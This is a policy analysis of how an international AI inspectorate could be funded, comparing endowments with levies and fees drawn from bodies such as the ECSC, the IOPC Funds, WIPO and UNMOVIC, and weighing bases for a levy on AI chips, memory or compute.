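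The World Health Organization sought the largest endowment and had the least to start with. In February 2025, weeks after the United States announced that it was leaving the organization, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus proposed a 50-billion-dollar endowment. He called the idea "early-stage", according to Bloomberg's *WHO eyes $50b endowment fund to fill looming US gap* (2025). He expected it to yield between 1.5 and 2.5 billion dollars a year, which would have paid for most or all of the organization's work.

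That May the members instead dealt with the shortfall by raising their dues by 20 percent and approving a two-year budget of 4.2 billion dollars (WHO 2025). That was 21 percent less than planned (Think Global Health, *World Health Assembly Recap*). Fifty billion dollars would cover about 24 years of spending at that level, and governments that were already cutting their aid were unlikely to provide it.

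### Who would give the capital

If the two largest contributors supplied all 650 million dollars in proportion to their dues, the United States would give about 340 million and China 310 million, or roughly five years' dues each. An endowment large enough to replace their dues entirely would cost them 1.65 billion and 1.5 billion. Congress has approved larger sums for the Pacific islands, so the amounts are not absurd. As with a reserve, the inspectorate should collect the money before the treaty takes effect. Neither government would want to pay first, so a third party could hold the deposits until both had arrived.

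A government that donates capital to an endowment loses most of its control over the money. The United States has given 81 million dollars to the Crop Trust's endowment, more than a quarter of all donations (Crop Trust 2026). Washington dismantled its foreign aid agency in 2025, but the capital it had already donated stayed in the fund. China does not appear on the list of donors.

Conditions and installments would give governments back their control over the inspectorate's funding. A government that pays over ten years can stop in the second year, and one with a right to a refund on leaving would be paid to leave. The treaty should rule out refunds and require the full sum at the start. Even then, a government that had just paid five years' dues in advance might feel entitled to skip a few years' payments, and it could try to freeze the investments if the inspectorate kept them within its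 reach.

The other members could fund the endowment instead, by each paying 3.7 years' dues on top of their normal bills. Japan would owe about 78 million and Germany about 64 million, less than the 83 million Germany has given to preserve seeds. These members want the inspections and have little reason to sabotage them. But if American allies supplied nearly all the capital, Beijing could say that the inspectorate belonged to the other side, and its findings on Chinese data centers would carry less weight in China. A contribution from every member, however small, would help counter that claim.

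AI companies could easily afford the whole sum. So far, technology companies have shown little interest in endowments like the Crop Trust's. The trust's first large gift from the industry was 2 million dollars from Google, which went to projects rather than the endowment. Private donors sometimes consider larger gifts of capital. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropy, planned a 100 million dollar endowment for the World Maritime University in Sweden, according to Offshore Energy's *Nippon Foundation to Set Aside USD 100 Million for World Maritime University*. However, the university does not inspect its donors, as an inspectorate endowed by AI companies would.

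A company that gives cash without conditions has no legal hold over the inspectorate, but it could still influence the inspectorate's managers if they hoped for a second gift. The inspectorate should therefore accept company money only once, before the first inspection, and from enough companies that none supplies more than perhaps a tenth.

### Why AI shares are a poor holding

Companies might prefer to give shares, which cost them no cash. There is a reasonable case for accepting them. If the AI industry grows quickly, the inspectorate will need more money to inspect more sites, but its shares will probably be worth more too, so a small early gift could eventually pay for all its inspections.

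The endowment should not hold shares in AI companies, because the inspectorate would then lose money whenever it caught one of them breaking the rules. Even if the inspectors ignored this, governments and rival companies would not believe them. The inspectorate would also often know about violations before investors did, and would then have to either sell its shares on inside information or keep them and knowingly take the loss.

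The treaty could cut the value of the shares. Limits on AI training restrict what these companies can sell, so stricter enforcement would shrink the fund that pays for inspections. An endowment concentrated in one industry would also have worse years than the Crop Trust's diversified fund, which still lost a quarter of its value. If the shares are not traded on a stock exchange, the inspectorate may be unable to sell them during a payment stop.

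The inspectorate could accept shares if they went straight to an independent trustee with orders to sell them on a schedule fixed in advance. The inspectorate would then receive cash and never own a stake in a company it inspects.

Ordinary investment funds cause a milder form of the same problem. The IMF keeps 58 percent of its endowment in shares, and any broad share fund now includes the big AI and chip companies, which the inspectorate would have to exclude. The Crop Trust's investment committee concluded in 2023 that its climate rules had not materially reduced its returns, so some exclusions cost little. Excluding AI companies would probably cost more, since they have driven much of the stock market's recent growth.

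### Whether an endowed inspectorate answers to anyone

Governments may object that a body that needs no yearly contributions answers to nobody. Members use budget debates to ask what an organization has achieved, and managers listen because they need the money. An inspectorate has more power to misuse than a seed bank, since it can enter data centers and accuse governments of breaking a treaty. The objection is serious for an endowment of 7.5 billion dollars, because members could then restrain the inspectorate only through its rules and appointments, which they might be unable to change without American and Chinese consent.

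The objection is much weaker against a fund of 650 million, which would yield only about 9 percent of the budget. The inspectorate would still depend on the other members for 174 million a year. If most of them lost confidence in it, they could close it by refusing to pay, but the United States and China could no longer do so by themselves.

Endowed organizations also have boards that control their spending. The United Nations University's council approves its budget, and the IMF's executive board must approve every transfer from the endowment. The inspectorate should not copy the IMF's rule if its board decides by consensus, because a member that owed money could then block the transfer, as it could with a reserve. The treaty should set the payout by formula and let a majority of the board decide how to spend it.

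The Crop Trust's experience partly supports critics of endowments. Its donors have their own council, but an external review found that participation had been modest. Governments that have already paid may lose interest. To keep them involved, the treaty could require an outside review every five years and a vote on the results. If members ever voted to close the inspectorate, the capital should go to another international body rather than back to the donors, because the largest donors would otherwise profit from closing it.

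## International bodies that live on levies and fees

An endowment has to be large because donors fill it only once. Levies, which are charges on an activity or product, and fees for services bring in money every year. If companies pay them directly, the money doesn't need approval from Congress or have to wait for Beijing's autumn transfer. Curl notes that such income "rarely covers all costs" of an international organization, but a few bodies have funded themselves with it for years, including one that inspected weapons sites.

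### The European Coal and Steel Community

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 to put two industries that supply wars under common control. The treaty let its executive, the High Authority, tax companies up to 1 percent of the average value of the coal and steel they produced, and set the rate itself. For a higher rate, it needed the member governments' consent by a two-thirds majority.

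Under *High Authority Decision No 2-52 ECSC* (1952), each company declared its output every month. On the 25th it paid the previous month's levy into bank or post office accounts that the High Authority had opened in the company's country. The High Authority subtracted the value of the coal used in making a tonne of steel, so that nobody paid twice on the same coal.

Late payers owed an extra 1 percent for each month of arrears under *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952). A company that knowingly gave false figures risked a fine of up to 1 percent of its yearly turnover. The High Authority could enforce its demands for money through the national courts.

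The levy raised 43 million dollars in its first 13 months (ECSC 1954). The High Authority did not need that much for long. *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953–2002)*, published by CVCE, a research center on European integration, shows the rate rising to 0.9 percent in July 1953 and falling to 0.2 percent by 1962. It then stayed between 0.2 and about 0.3 percent until the mid-1990s, and dropped to zero in 1998, four years before the treaty expired. In the budget for 1975, the levy brought in almost five times the Community's administrative spending (European Commission 1974). Most of the rest went to research, displaced workers and cheap loans. The Community could therefore have paid its staff even if a large part of the income had failed to arrive.

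German companies paid 47 percent of the levy in those first months and French ones 30 percent, so the Community depended on two countries even more than an AI inspectorate would on the UN scale. The levy had one partial test against a hostile large member. In July 1965 France began a seven-month boycott of the Council, where the governments met, in a quarrel over farm money and voting rules. The coal and steel levy rose from 0.2 to 0.25 percent that same month and stayed there for two years. The boycott could not block the increase because setting the rate didn't require France's vote.

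France did not tell its steelmakers to stop paying, however, and the levy would have been at risk if it had, because the system relied on courts in six neighboring countries to collect an international body's bills from their own companies. American courts would do that for an AI inspectorate only if a law required it, and Chinese courts only while the leadership wanted it.

### The oil spill funds

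The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), based in London, compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. The main fund has 123 member states. Any company or other body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pays into it, and governments normally do not contribute.

Each government reports who received how much oil, and the IOPC Funds then invoice the receivers directly. The Funds billed 261 contributors for more than 62 million pounds in 2025, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). By that November, contributors had paid 99.58 percent of everything the main fund had ever charged, a far better record than any UN body described so far.

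The members still vote on the levy every autumn, when they estimate the coming claims and set the total. It fell to 34.5 million pounds for payment in March 2026 (IOPC Funds, *The November 2025 sessions of the governing bodies*, 2025). Only 5.9 million pounds of the 2026 spending is for administration. The yearly vote does little harm because the money does not come from the members' treasuries. A government would save no money by voting the levy down, though its oil companies might ask it to.

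A company that pays late owes interest, which older rules from the IOPC Funds (2018) set at 2 percentage points above the London banks' base rate. The Funds' director can also sue the company, and member states write this right into national law, as the Parliament of Grenada did in its *Oil Pollution Damage Compensation Fund International Convention Act* (2021).

The government also faces a penalty. If one of its companies is two years behind on its contributions, the Funds assess the government's own claims after a spill but postpone payment until the debt is settled. The Funds still pay fishermen and hotels. At the end of February 2026 the penalty applied to 15 states, according to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). Russia was one of them, because of unpaid contributions. Two tankers, Volgoneft 212 and Volgoneft 239, caused spills in Russia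 in 2024, so the Funds would not reimburse any of Moscow's clean-up costs until those debts were paid.

#### States that do not report

The Funds can bill only for oil they know about, and some governments do not report it. The Dominican Republic has not filed a report in 26 years of membership, and Syria has not filed one in 16. According to the IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025), 31 states and territories had overdue reports in October 2025.

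The Funds lose less money to the missing reports than the list suggests. They expected 17 of the missing reporters to declare no oil, and the reports they had received covered about 97 percent of the expected oil, up from 91 percent a year earlier. The director has also been allowed to bill on estimates since late 2023. In March 2025 he sent such invoices for six states with long gaps in their reporting, including Syria and Panama, according to the IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). Panama filed its missing reports the same year. The staff now compare what governments declare with commercial trade data.

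The treaty also makes a state liable for money the Funds lose because the state failed to submit its oil reports. In the IOPC Funds' *Measures Encouraging the Submission of Oil Reports* (2025), the director proposed postponing a state's compensation until the state had settled such a loss. The rule the Funds circulated in April 2026 did not include this proposal.

An AI inspectorate would be better placed on this point because it would already be counting chips. But a levy would give companies as well as governments a reason to hide them.

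#### Missing the two largest economies

Companies in India account for 17 percent of the oil that the levy is based on, and those in Japan and South Korea for about 10 percent each. The United States is only an observer, and China takes part for Hong Kong alone, which accounts for 0.41 percent. Both countries run domestic compensation funds instead. If mainland China joined, its oil importers would probably owe about a quarter of the total.

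So the Funds show that a levy can work for decades without Washington and Beijing. They offer little evidence of what happens when one of the two is a member and turns against the levy. Japanese oil importers have a good reason to pay for a scheme that protects Japanese coasts, whatever the Americans do, but Japanese companies would get much less from an inspectorate that could not enter American data centers.

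Sanctions can also stop a levy. Western sanctions keep Iran's contributions from reaching the IOPC Funds, and Iran has asked for leniency, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*. The Funds have waived the interest since 2023 and still cover spills there. Their paper *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) argues that sanctions laws don't bind an intergovernmental organization but concedes that they can cause practical difficulties. The Funds could be patient because Iran received only about 1 percent of the oil in question.

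### The World Intellectual Property Organization

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, lives mainly on fees for services that its users want. An inventor who files one international application there gets up to 30 months to decide in which countries to seek a patent, and WIPO runs similar systems for trademarks and designs. Fees supply roughly 95 percent of its income of nearly 500 million Swiss francs a year, and patent applications alone bring in about three-quarters of the total. Member states' dues make up most of the rest. The American contribution is a little over 1 million francs, so if Washington withheld it, WIPO would lose about a quarter of one percent of its income.

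The basic fee for a patent application, 1,330 francs, stayed the same for well over a decade after 2008 without needing annual approval. Enforcing it costs almost nothing, because an application lapses if the applicant doesn't pay after a reminder.

Like other international bodies, WIPO depends on China and the United States. In 2024 it received about 274,000 international patent applications, and 45 percent of them came from these two countries, about 70,000 from China and 54,000 from the United States. But thousands of companies and universities decide separately whether to file, and Huawei, the largest applicant, accounted for only 2 or 3 percent of applications.

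Either government could still cut off much of the money. Applicants usually pay their national patent office, which forwards WIPO's share, and an office could keep that share. A government could also leave the patent treaty. Either step would hurt its own inventors first, and they would complain. When Washington fought over WIPO in 2020, it did so by campaigning against the Chinese candidate to lead the agency, and a Singaporean won.

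An economic slump is the more common danger for WIPO. Patent applications fell by about 5 percent in 2009 and 2 percent in 2023. The agency aims to keep reserves worth a quarter of its two-year budget, or six months of spending, and has held more than that in recent years.

An AI inspectorate would find it hard to copy the fees, since few companies want an inspection for its own sake. It would have to tie the inspection to something companies value, such as a certificate that lets them buy advanced chips. Withholding the certificate because a company hasn't paid its own fee is fairer than withholding it because a government hasn't paid, though the inspectorate would still have to publish the reason.

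### Inspectors paid from Iraq's oil

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Council made Iraq liable for the cost, but Iraq did not pay. For its first five years, UNSCOM relied mostly on voluntary contributions and Iraqi assets frozen abroad. Governments lent it aircraft and inspectors, and kept paying the inspectors' salaries.

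That changed when the Council allowed Iraq to sell oil under UN supervision to buy food and medicine. Sales began in December 1996, and 0.8 percent of the proceeds went to the inspectors. Buyers paid into a UN account at a bank in New York, so Baghdad could not withhold the money. It could reduce the inspectors' income only by stopping sales, as it did for a month in 2002, or by smuggling oil outside the program, which it did on a large scale. The program sold about 64 billion dollars' worth of oil before it ended in 2003, so the inspectors' share was roughly 500 million dollars.

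Steady money also let UNMOVIC employ its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them, as its predecessor, UNSCOM, had done. Soon after UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, reports emerged that American intelligence had used it to spy on the Iraqi leadership. Borrowed staff would be a similar risk for an AI inspectorate, particularly during a payment stop, when an offer of free experts from a friendly government would be hard to refuse.

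For almost three years UNMOVIC had money but no access to Iraq, so it trained people and studied satellite pictures. Iraq let it in in November 2002, and it carried out more than 700 inspections before leaving ahead of the invasion in March 2003. The United States then sent its own search teams and did not invite UNMOVIC back. The oil money stopped that year, but UNMOVIC kept going on its savings until the Security Council closed it in June 2007 and gave the remaining money, about 60 million dollars, to Iraq.

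So these inspectors kept operating for more than three years after their income stopped, which none of the bodies funded by assessed contributions could have done. But the money could not get them back into Iraq, and it did not protect them from the Council.

The design itself doesn't transfer to an AI inspectorate, because it depended on a defeated country under sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would let a foreign body take a cut of its exports as a punishment. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also have vetoed the oil program's renewal, which came up about every six months.

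### The shipping charge that governments keep putting off

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has spent several years working on what would be the first global charge on greenhouse gas emissions. Its members approved a draft, the Net-Zero Framework, in April 2025. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that under that version, ships that missed their cleaner-fuel targets would have bought "remedial units", and the proceeds would have gone into a new fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. Estimates of the yearly income ran to 10 billion dollars or more. Shipowners would have paid the fund without going through their governments, and port authorities could have detained ships that didn't comply.

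The charge has raised nothing so far. Members were due to adopt the framework in October 2025, but the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed it. Members then approved a Saudi motion to wait a year, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

In September 2026, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework had come through another round of talks largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and oil producers to weaken it. But on 4 December the members ended their meeting in London without holding the session that was to adopt it. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries had backed the core of the design,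 including the fund. China was among the framework's supporters.

Negotiators will start on a different text in April 2027. The outline they agreed would let shipping companies invest in their own green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, that ships would first have to comply in 2030, and that Washington rejects any global carbon levy.

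The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote could have made the later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a sensible concern, since ports and ship registries in many countries would have to apply the rules. But avoiding votes also lets the United States, with one vote and a small merchant fleet, hold up a charge that most members want, much as the habit of consensus has held down the IAEA's budgets.

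The dispute is partly about climate policy, and the sum at stake is more than 30 times the Example inspectorate's budget. A smaller charge for a body that Washington had agreed to join would meet less resistance. But an inspectorate that started on assessed contributions and tried to add a levy later would probably face the same tactics. Opponents only have to delay a new charge, and they can pressure the weakest countries that support it. The founding treaty therefore has to include the levy and its first rate.

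### What made the income independent

| Charge | What it raised | Who sets the rate | Where the money goes first | How a great power could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel levy | 43 million dollars in 13 months | High Authority, up to 1 percent | Its own accounts | Forbid companies to pay, in breach of the treaty |
| Oil spill levy | 62 million pounds billed in 2025 | Member states, every year | The Funds' own accounts | Stay out, stop reporting, or block transfers by sanctions |
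| WIPO fees | Nearly 500 million francs a year | Member states, seldom | Mostly national patent offices | Keep the fees or leave the patent treaty |
| Share of Iraq's oil | About 500 million dollars in all | Security Council | UN account in New York | Veto the next renewal |
| Shipping charge | Nothing | IMO members | A planned fund | Threaten the countries that would vote for it |

A permanent rate helps because a hostile government then has to assemble a majority against it, while under annual budgets it only has to prevent agreement. The oil spill funds have no permanent rate but still collect almost everything they charge. It seems to matter more that the governments voting on the charge do not pay it, so no finance ministry has to find the money and no US appropriation can expire.

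The organization should also receive its money directly. Unlike the High Authority, WIPO is exposed here because national offices hold much of its income before passing it on. Customs services or tax offices would be the obvious collectors for a levy on AI chips, and they could also keep the money.

With these features, money keeps flowing when a government does nothing, whereas under assessed contributions inaction stops it, which is how many of the American delays came about. This is a large improvement against neglect, shutdowns and quarrels between Congress and the White House. It helps much less against a determined president, who could use a single sanctions order, like the one against officials of the International Criminal Court, to forbid American companies to pay. Beijing would only need to instruct its companies not to pay.

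A levy also leaves the inspectorate as dependent on the two countries as before. If the Example inspectorate raised its entire 300 million dollars from companies, American and Chinese companies might pay 45 percent, which is their share of WIPO's patent applications. The inspectorate would then lose 135 million a year if both governments banned these payments. The remaining 165 million would be 9 million less than under the UN scale, and the yearly gap for core work would be 35 million instead of 26 million.

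With monthly payments like those of the coal and steel producers, the inspectorate would notice a stop within weeks, whereas a government that misses a January bill may just be late. But the other payers' money would also arrive monthly, so the inspectorate would be 11 million dollars short in the first month if it kept spending in full. It would need a reserve from the day it opened. A reserve of half a year's spending, like WIPO's, would be 150 million dollars. That would cover the funding gap for core work for about four years if management immediately cut everything else.

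## Designing a levy on AI chips or computing power

The AI industry is so large that a tiny levy could pay for inspections. If companies sold 500 billion dollars' worth of AI chips a year, a levy of 0.06 percent would raise the Example inspectorate's whole budget of 300 million dollars. That is 30 dollars on a chip that costs 50,000. The 500 billion is a round figure, but the scale is realistic. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States alone imported 143.2 billion dollars' worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, although some of these were probably ordinary servers.

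Collecting the money is harder, because nearly every AI chip comes from a company that answers to Washington, to Beijing or to a government that relies on American protection.

### Proposals to charge the AI industry

Most existing proposals would raise money for American governments. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that cities, states or Congress could adopt, including an AI chip tariff or export fee. Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centers, according to *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading proponent of taxing the industry. The Tax Foundation reports that Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund".

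Other proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. According to Digital Today, the investor Mark Cuban suggests charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens and exempting open-source models and use on personal devices. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also favor a surcharge on model use, because they expect automation to erode the taxes governments now collect.

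Senator Bernie Sanders would let companies pay an AI tax in shares, according to Thomson Reuters. An inspectorate should refuse such payments, just as its endowment should not hold AI shares.

An AI inspectorate would already be enforcing permits, so its levy only has to raise money and can be too small to change what anyone builds. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead proposes taxing training data to slow AI down. One reader replied that such taxes suit problems with billions of participants. Because perhaps 20 organizations could advance AI significantly, the reader argued, requiring an international permit would work better.

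The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes an international fund to which large technology companies would donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. The fund would start with 1 to 3 billion dollars and help countries with little AI capacity pay for skills, computing power and data. It would not pay for inspections. At those rates, 500 billion dollars in annual chip sales would yield 50 to 250 million dollars, but the companies could stop donating at any time.

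The proposal closest to an inspectorate's needs is a pooled fund for safety assessments. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or 10 to 50 million dollars for each of the largest. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on the company it was examining. Six companies paying 50 million dollars each would cover the Example inspectorate's budget. But this scheme is also voluntary, and the companies that objected most to their assessments would have the most reason to leave.

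### What to charge

Each possible base would need a different rate to raise 300 million dollars a year:

| Base | Size of the base | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales | 500 billion dollars a year, a round figure | 0.06 percent |
| Wafers | 122 billion dollars, the revenue that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reported for 2025 | 0.25 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 35 billion dollars in 2025, by the memory maker Micron's estimate | 0.9 percent |
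| Installed computing power | The equivalent of 15 million H100 chips, an assumption | 20 dollars a year per chip |
| Training runs | At most about 1.1 million dollars of computing per permitted run | 10 percent of the cost of 2,700 runs |
| Audits | About 45 companies, Curl's count | 6.7 million dollars per company |
| Tokens | 600 trillion a year | 50 cents per million, Cuban's upper limit |

A levy on sales could use figures that auditors already check at the big listed chip companies, but chips are often invoiced in one country and shipped to another. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported 104 billion dollars of revenue for 2025, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), and most of those chips presumably never reached a data center in Singapore. The chips Google designs for its own data centers have no sale price. A fixed fee per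 unit of computing power, due when a chip leaves the factory, avoids both problems. Designers could still avoid the fee by keeping a chip just below the threshold at which it applies, much as Nvidia built slower versions for China to comply with American export rules.

Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, are easy to count because very few factories can produce the most advanced chips. But many of TSMC's wafers carry phone chips. A levy on wafers would either charge phone makers too or rely on TSMC's records of which wafers carried AI chips.

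High-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, is a cleaner base for the levy because AI chips use most of it. Two South Korean companies and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. A designer could avoid the levy by using ordinary memory, but the chip would be slower at most AI work, and nobody would accept that to save 0.9 percent of the memory bill.

A yearly charge on installed chips would fit the inspectors' work best, because they have to watch a chip for as long as it runs, and a levy on its sale brings in money only once. The inspectorate would also have its own count of the chips, so operators could avoid paying only by hiding some. That would already break the treaty, and a charge of 20 dollars a year per chip would give them little reason to take the risk.

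A fee on training runs would raise very little. The largest run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits would take one H100 about 555,000 hours at half speed. At a plausible rental price of 2 dollars an hour, that run would cost 1.1 million dollars. The inspectorate would need to charge for thousands of such runs every year, and companies could split a run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

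Audits are easy to count, but Curl expects them to raise 10 million dollars a year, which would cover only 12 days of the Example inspectorate's spending. He notes that listed American companies spend an average of 2.2 million dollars a year to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting law. If his 45 AI companies each paid that much for audits, the inspectorate would receive 99 million dollars a year, a third of its budget.

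A levy on tokens would raise far more. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1,200 trillion tokens a month. But each company decides how its models split text into tokens, so it could cut its bill by making each token longer. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would also spare many Chinese companies, which publish their models.

Profits would be a poor base for the levy, although governments know best how to tax them. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that the corporate income tax also fails for large multinationals. O'Neil (2025) considers energy, chips and computing time the most practical things to tax. Energy is the least useful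 of these to an inspectorate, because an electricity meter cannot distinguish AI from other computing.

### The American share of chip sales to China

Washington has already charged for AI chips, at rates hundreds of times higher than an inspectorate would need. In August 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he set the share at 25 percent for the more powerful H200, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel, according to Lawfare, an American website on national security law.

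In January 2026 the administration turned the charge into an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has no commercial reason to pass through the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the government requires a security review in the country, and that customs collects the 25 percent when the chip arrives. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that this tariff allows no such refund.

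The legal basis is weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports for that reason, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. The Export Control Reform Act also bans fees for export licenses. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that several former officials questioned whether the 15 percent share was legal, and that the licenses did not mention it. The Lawfare article calls the arrangement illegal and argues that companies and states can sue. The administration relies instead on a 1962 trade law that allows tariffs on imports for national security reasons, but Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that the tariff is in fact a tax on exports. Nvidia had little reason to sue, since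 the payment bought it access to Chinese customers.

The income was large but short-lived. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The American share would be up to 600 million dollars, enough to run the Example inspectorate for two years. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Beijing had already been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

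The money also went to the US Treasury, where American officials must deposit what they collect for the government. If US customs collected an inspectorate's levy, the proceeds could therefore be held up in the annual budget, as American dues can be, unless Congress passed a standing law to forward them to the inspectorate.

### Where to collect it

To keep the money from passing through the Treasury, an inspectorate has to receive it directly from companies, and each possible payer is subject to a different government.

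| Who pays | Whose law compels payment | Who could stop the money | What the levy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip designers | American | The US president or Congress | Chinese-designed chips |
| TSMC | Taiwanese | Taiwan, under pressure from Washington or Beijing | Chips from Chinese factories |
| Korean memory makers | South Korean | South Korea, under the same pressures | Micron's and Chinese memory |
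| ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines | Dutch and EU | The Netherlands or the EU, mainly under American pressure | Chinese-made machines |
| Data center operators | That of the country where the data center stands | Mostly the United States and China | Unreported data centers |
| Chinese chipmakers | Chinese | Beijing | Everyone else's chips |

Billing the American designers is simplest, but Washington could then block the levy. Billing data center operators would carry much the same risk, and that risk could soon grow. According to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad on 20 November 2026. He had not yet told his own officials. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) says he cited a $15 billion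 Google project in Finland, but did not explain how the tax would work or whether it would cover data centers that American companies lease.

TSMC is probably the best single collection point for the levy, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing, which claims it as part of China, would object to Taiwan signing the treaty as a state. An inspectorate could copy the World Trade Organization, which solved this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

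South Korea has no such problem with recognition, but Beijing could penalize the Chinese factories of its two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and 300 million dollars would be about 0.8 percent of the roughly 33 billion euros in sales it reported for 2025. It has also long sold older machines to Chinese chipmakers, so it is the only payer outside China through which a levy would reach part of the Chinese industry. However, each machine makes chips of all kinds for many years, so the levy would depend on when factories expand rather than on how much AI there is to inspect.

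A levy collected in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would keep bringing in money during an American shutdown or when a Chinese payment was late, because neither government would have to do anything. But American companies would bear most of the cost through higher chip prices, while Chinese companies that bought Chinese chips would pay nothing. Washington would resent this imbalance, which would grow as Beijing replaced Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. China could pay a fixed sum in place of the levy, but it could also withhold that sum.

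The United States can retaliate strongly. It already restricts what TSMC, Samsung and ASML may sell to China, partly because their products depend on American technology. On 16 November 2026 it also barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, Technopolis News reports. Foreign operators will have to certify that they have no such customers or find other suppliers. An inspectorate could enforce its levy the same way if member states let chipmakers supply only buyers whose chips had a levy receipt. But Washington could just as easily restrict supplies to make a small country stop collecting the levy.

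### American objections to international taxes

The US government has opposed international taxes for decades. One condition of the Helms-Biden law of 1999 was that the UN had not taxed Americans. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD's global minimum tax on company profits had no force in the United States. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. He made similar threats against supporters of the shipping charge.

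The objection in principle is that only an elected legislature should tax Americans, and that Congress cannot supervise spending it does not vote on. This is a fair point, because the levy is meant to avoid the annual vote. Congress would have to accept that loss of control knowingly when it approved the treaty.

The Trump administration is also unlikely to let a foreign body charge American data centers a levy, however low, because it protects them from its own chip tariff. The tariff spares chips for data centers in the United States, so nearly all of the 143.2 billion dollars of imports in the first half of 2026 were exempt. A levy of 0.06 percent on those imports would have raised 86 million dollars for an inspectorate in six months. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does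 not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

A fee for a service would have a better chance than a tax. American companies have paid the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent fees for decades. An AI inspectorate could charge 30 dollars to register each new chip, which would let the owner use it legally in any member state. The fee should be a fixed sum. In 1998 the US Supreme Court objected that a port fee depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services that exporters used. A percentage of the chip's price would have the same flaw.

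### When chip sales fall

The inspectorate's costs would not fall with chip sales, because inspectors would still have to watch the chips already in use. Worldwide semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001. A similar fall would cut the income from a 0.06 percent levy to 200 million dollars, just enough for the Example inspectorate's core work.

Government decisions could have similar effects. The investment bank Jefferies expects the American rules of 16 November to cost Nvidia 44 to 62 billion dollars in data center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. With a levy of 0.06 percent, an inspectorate would lose 26 to 37 million dollars, about a tenth of its budget, unless other buyers took the chips. Nvidia expects that they will.

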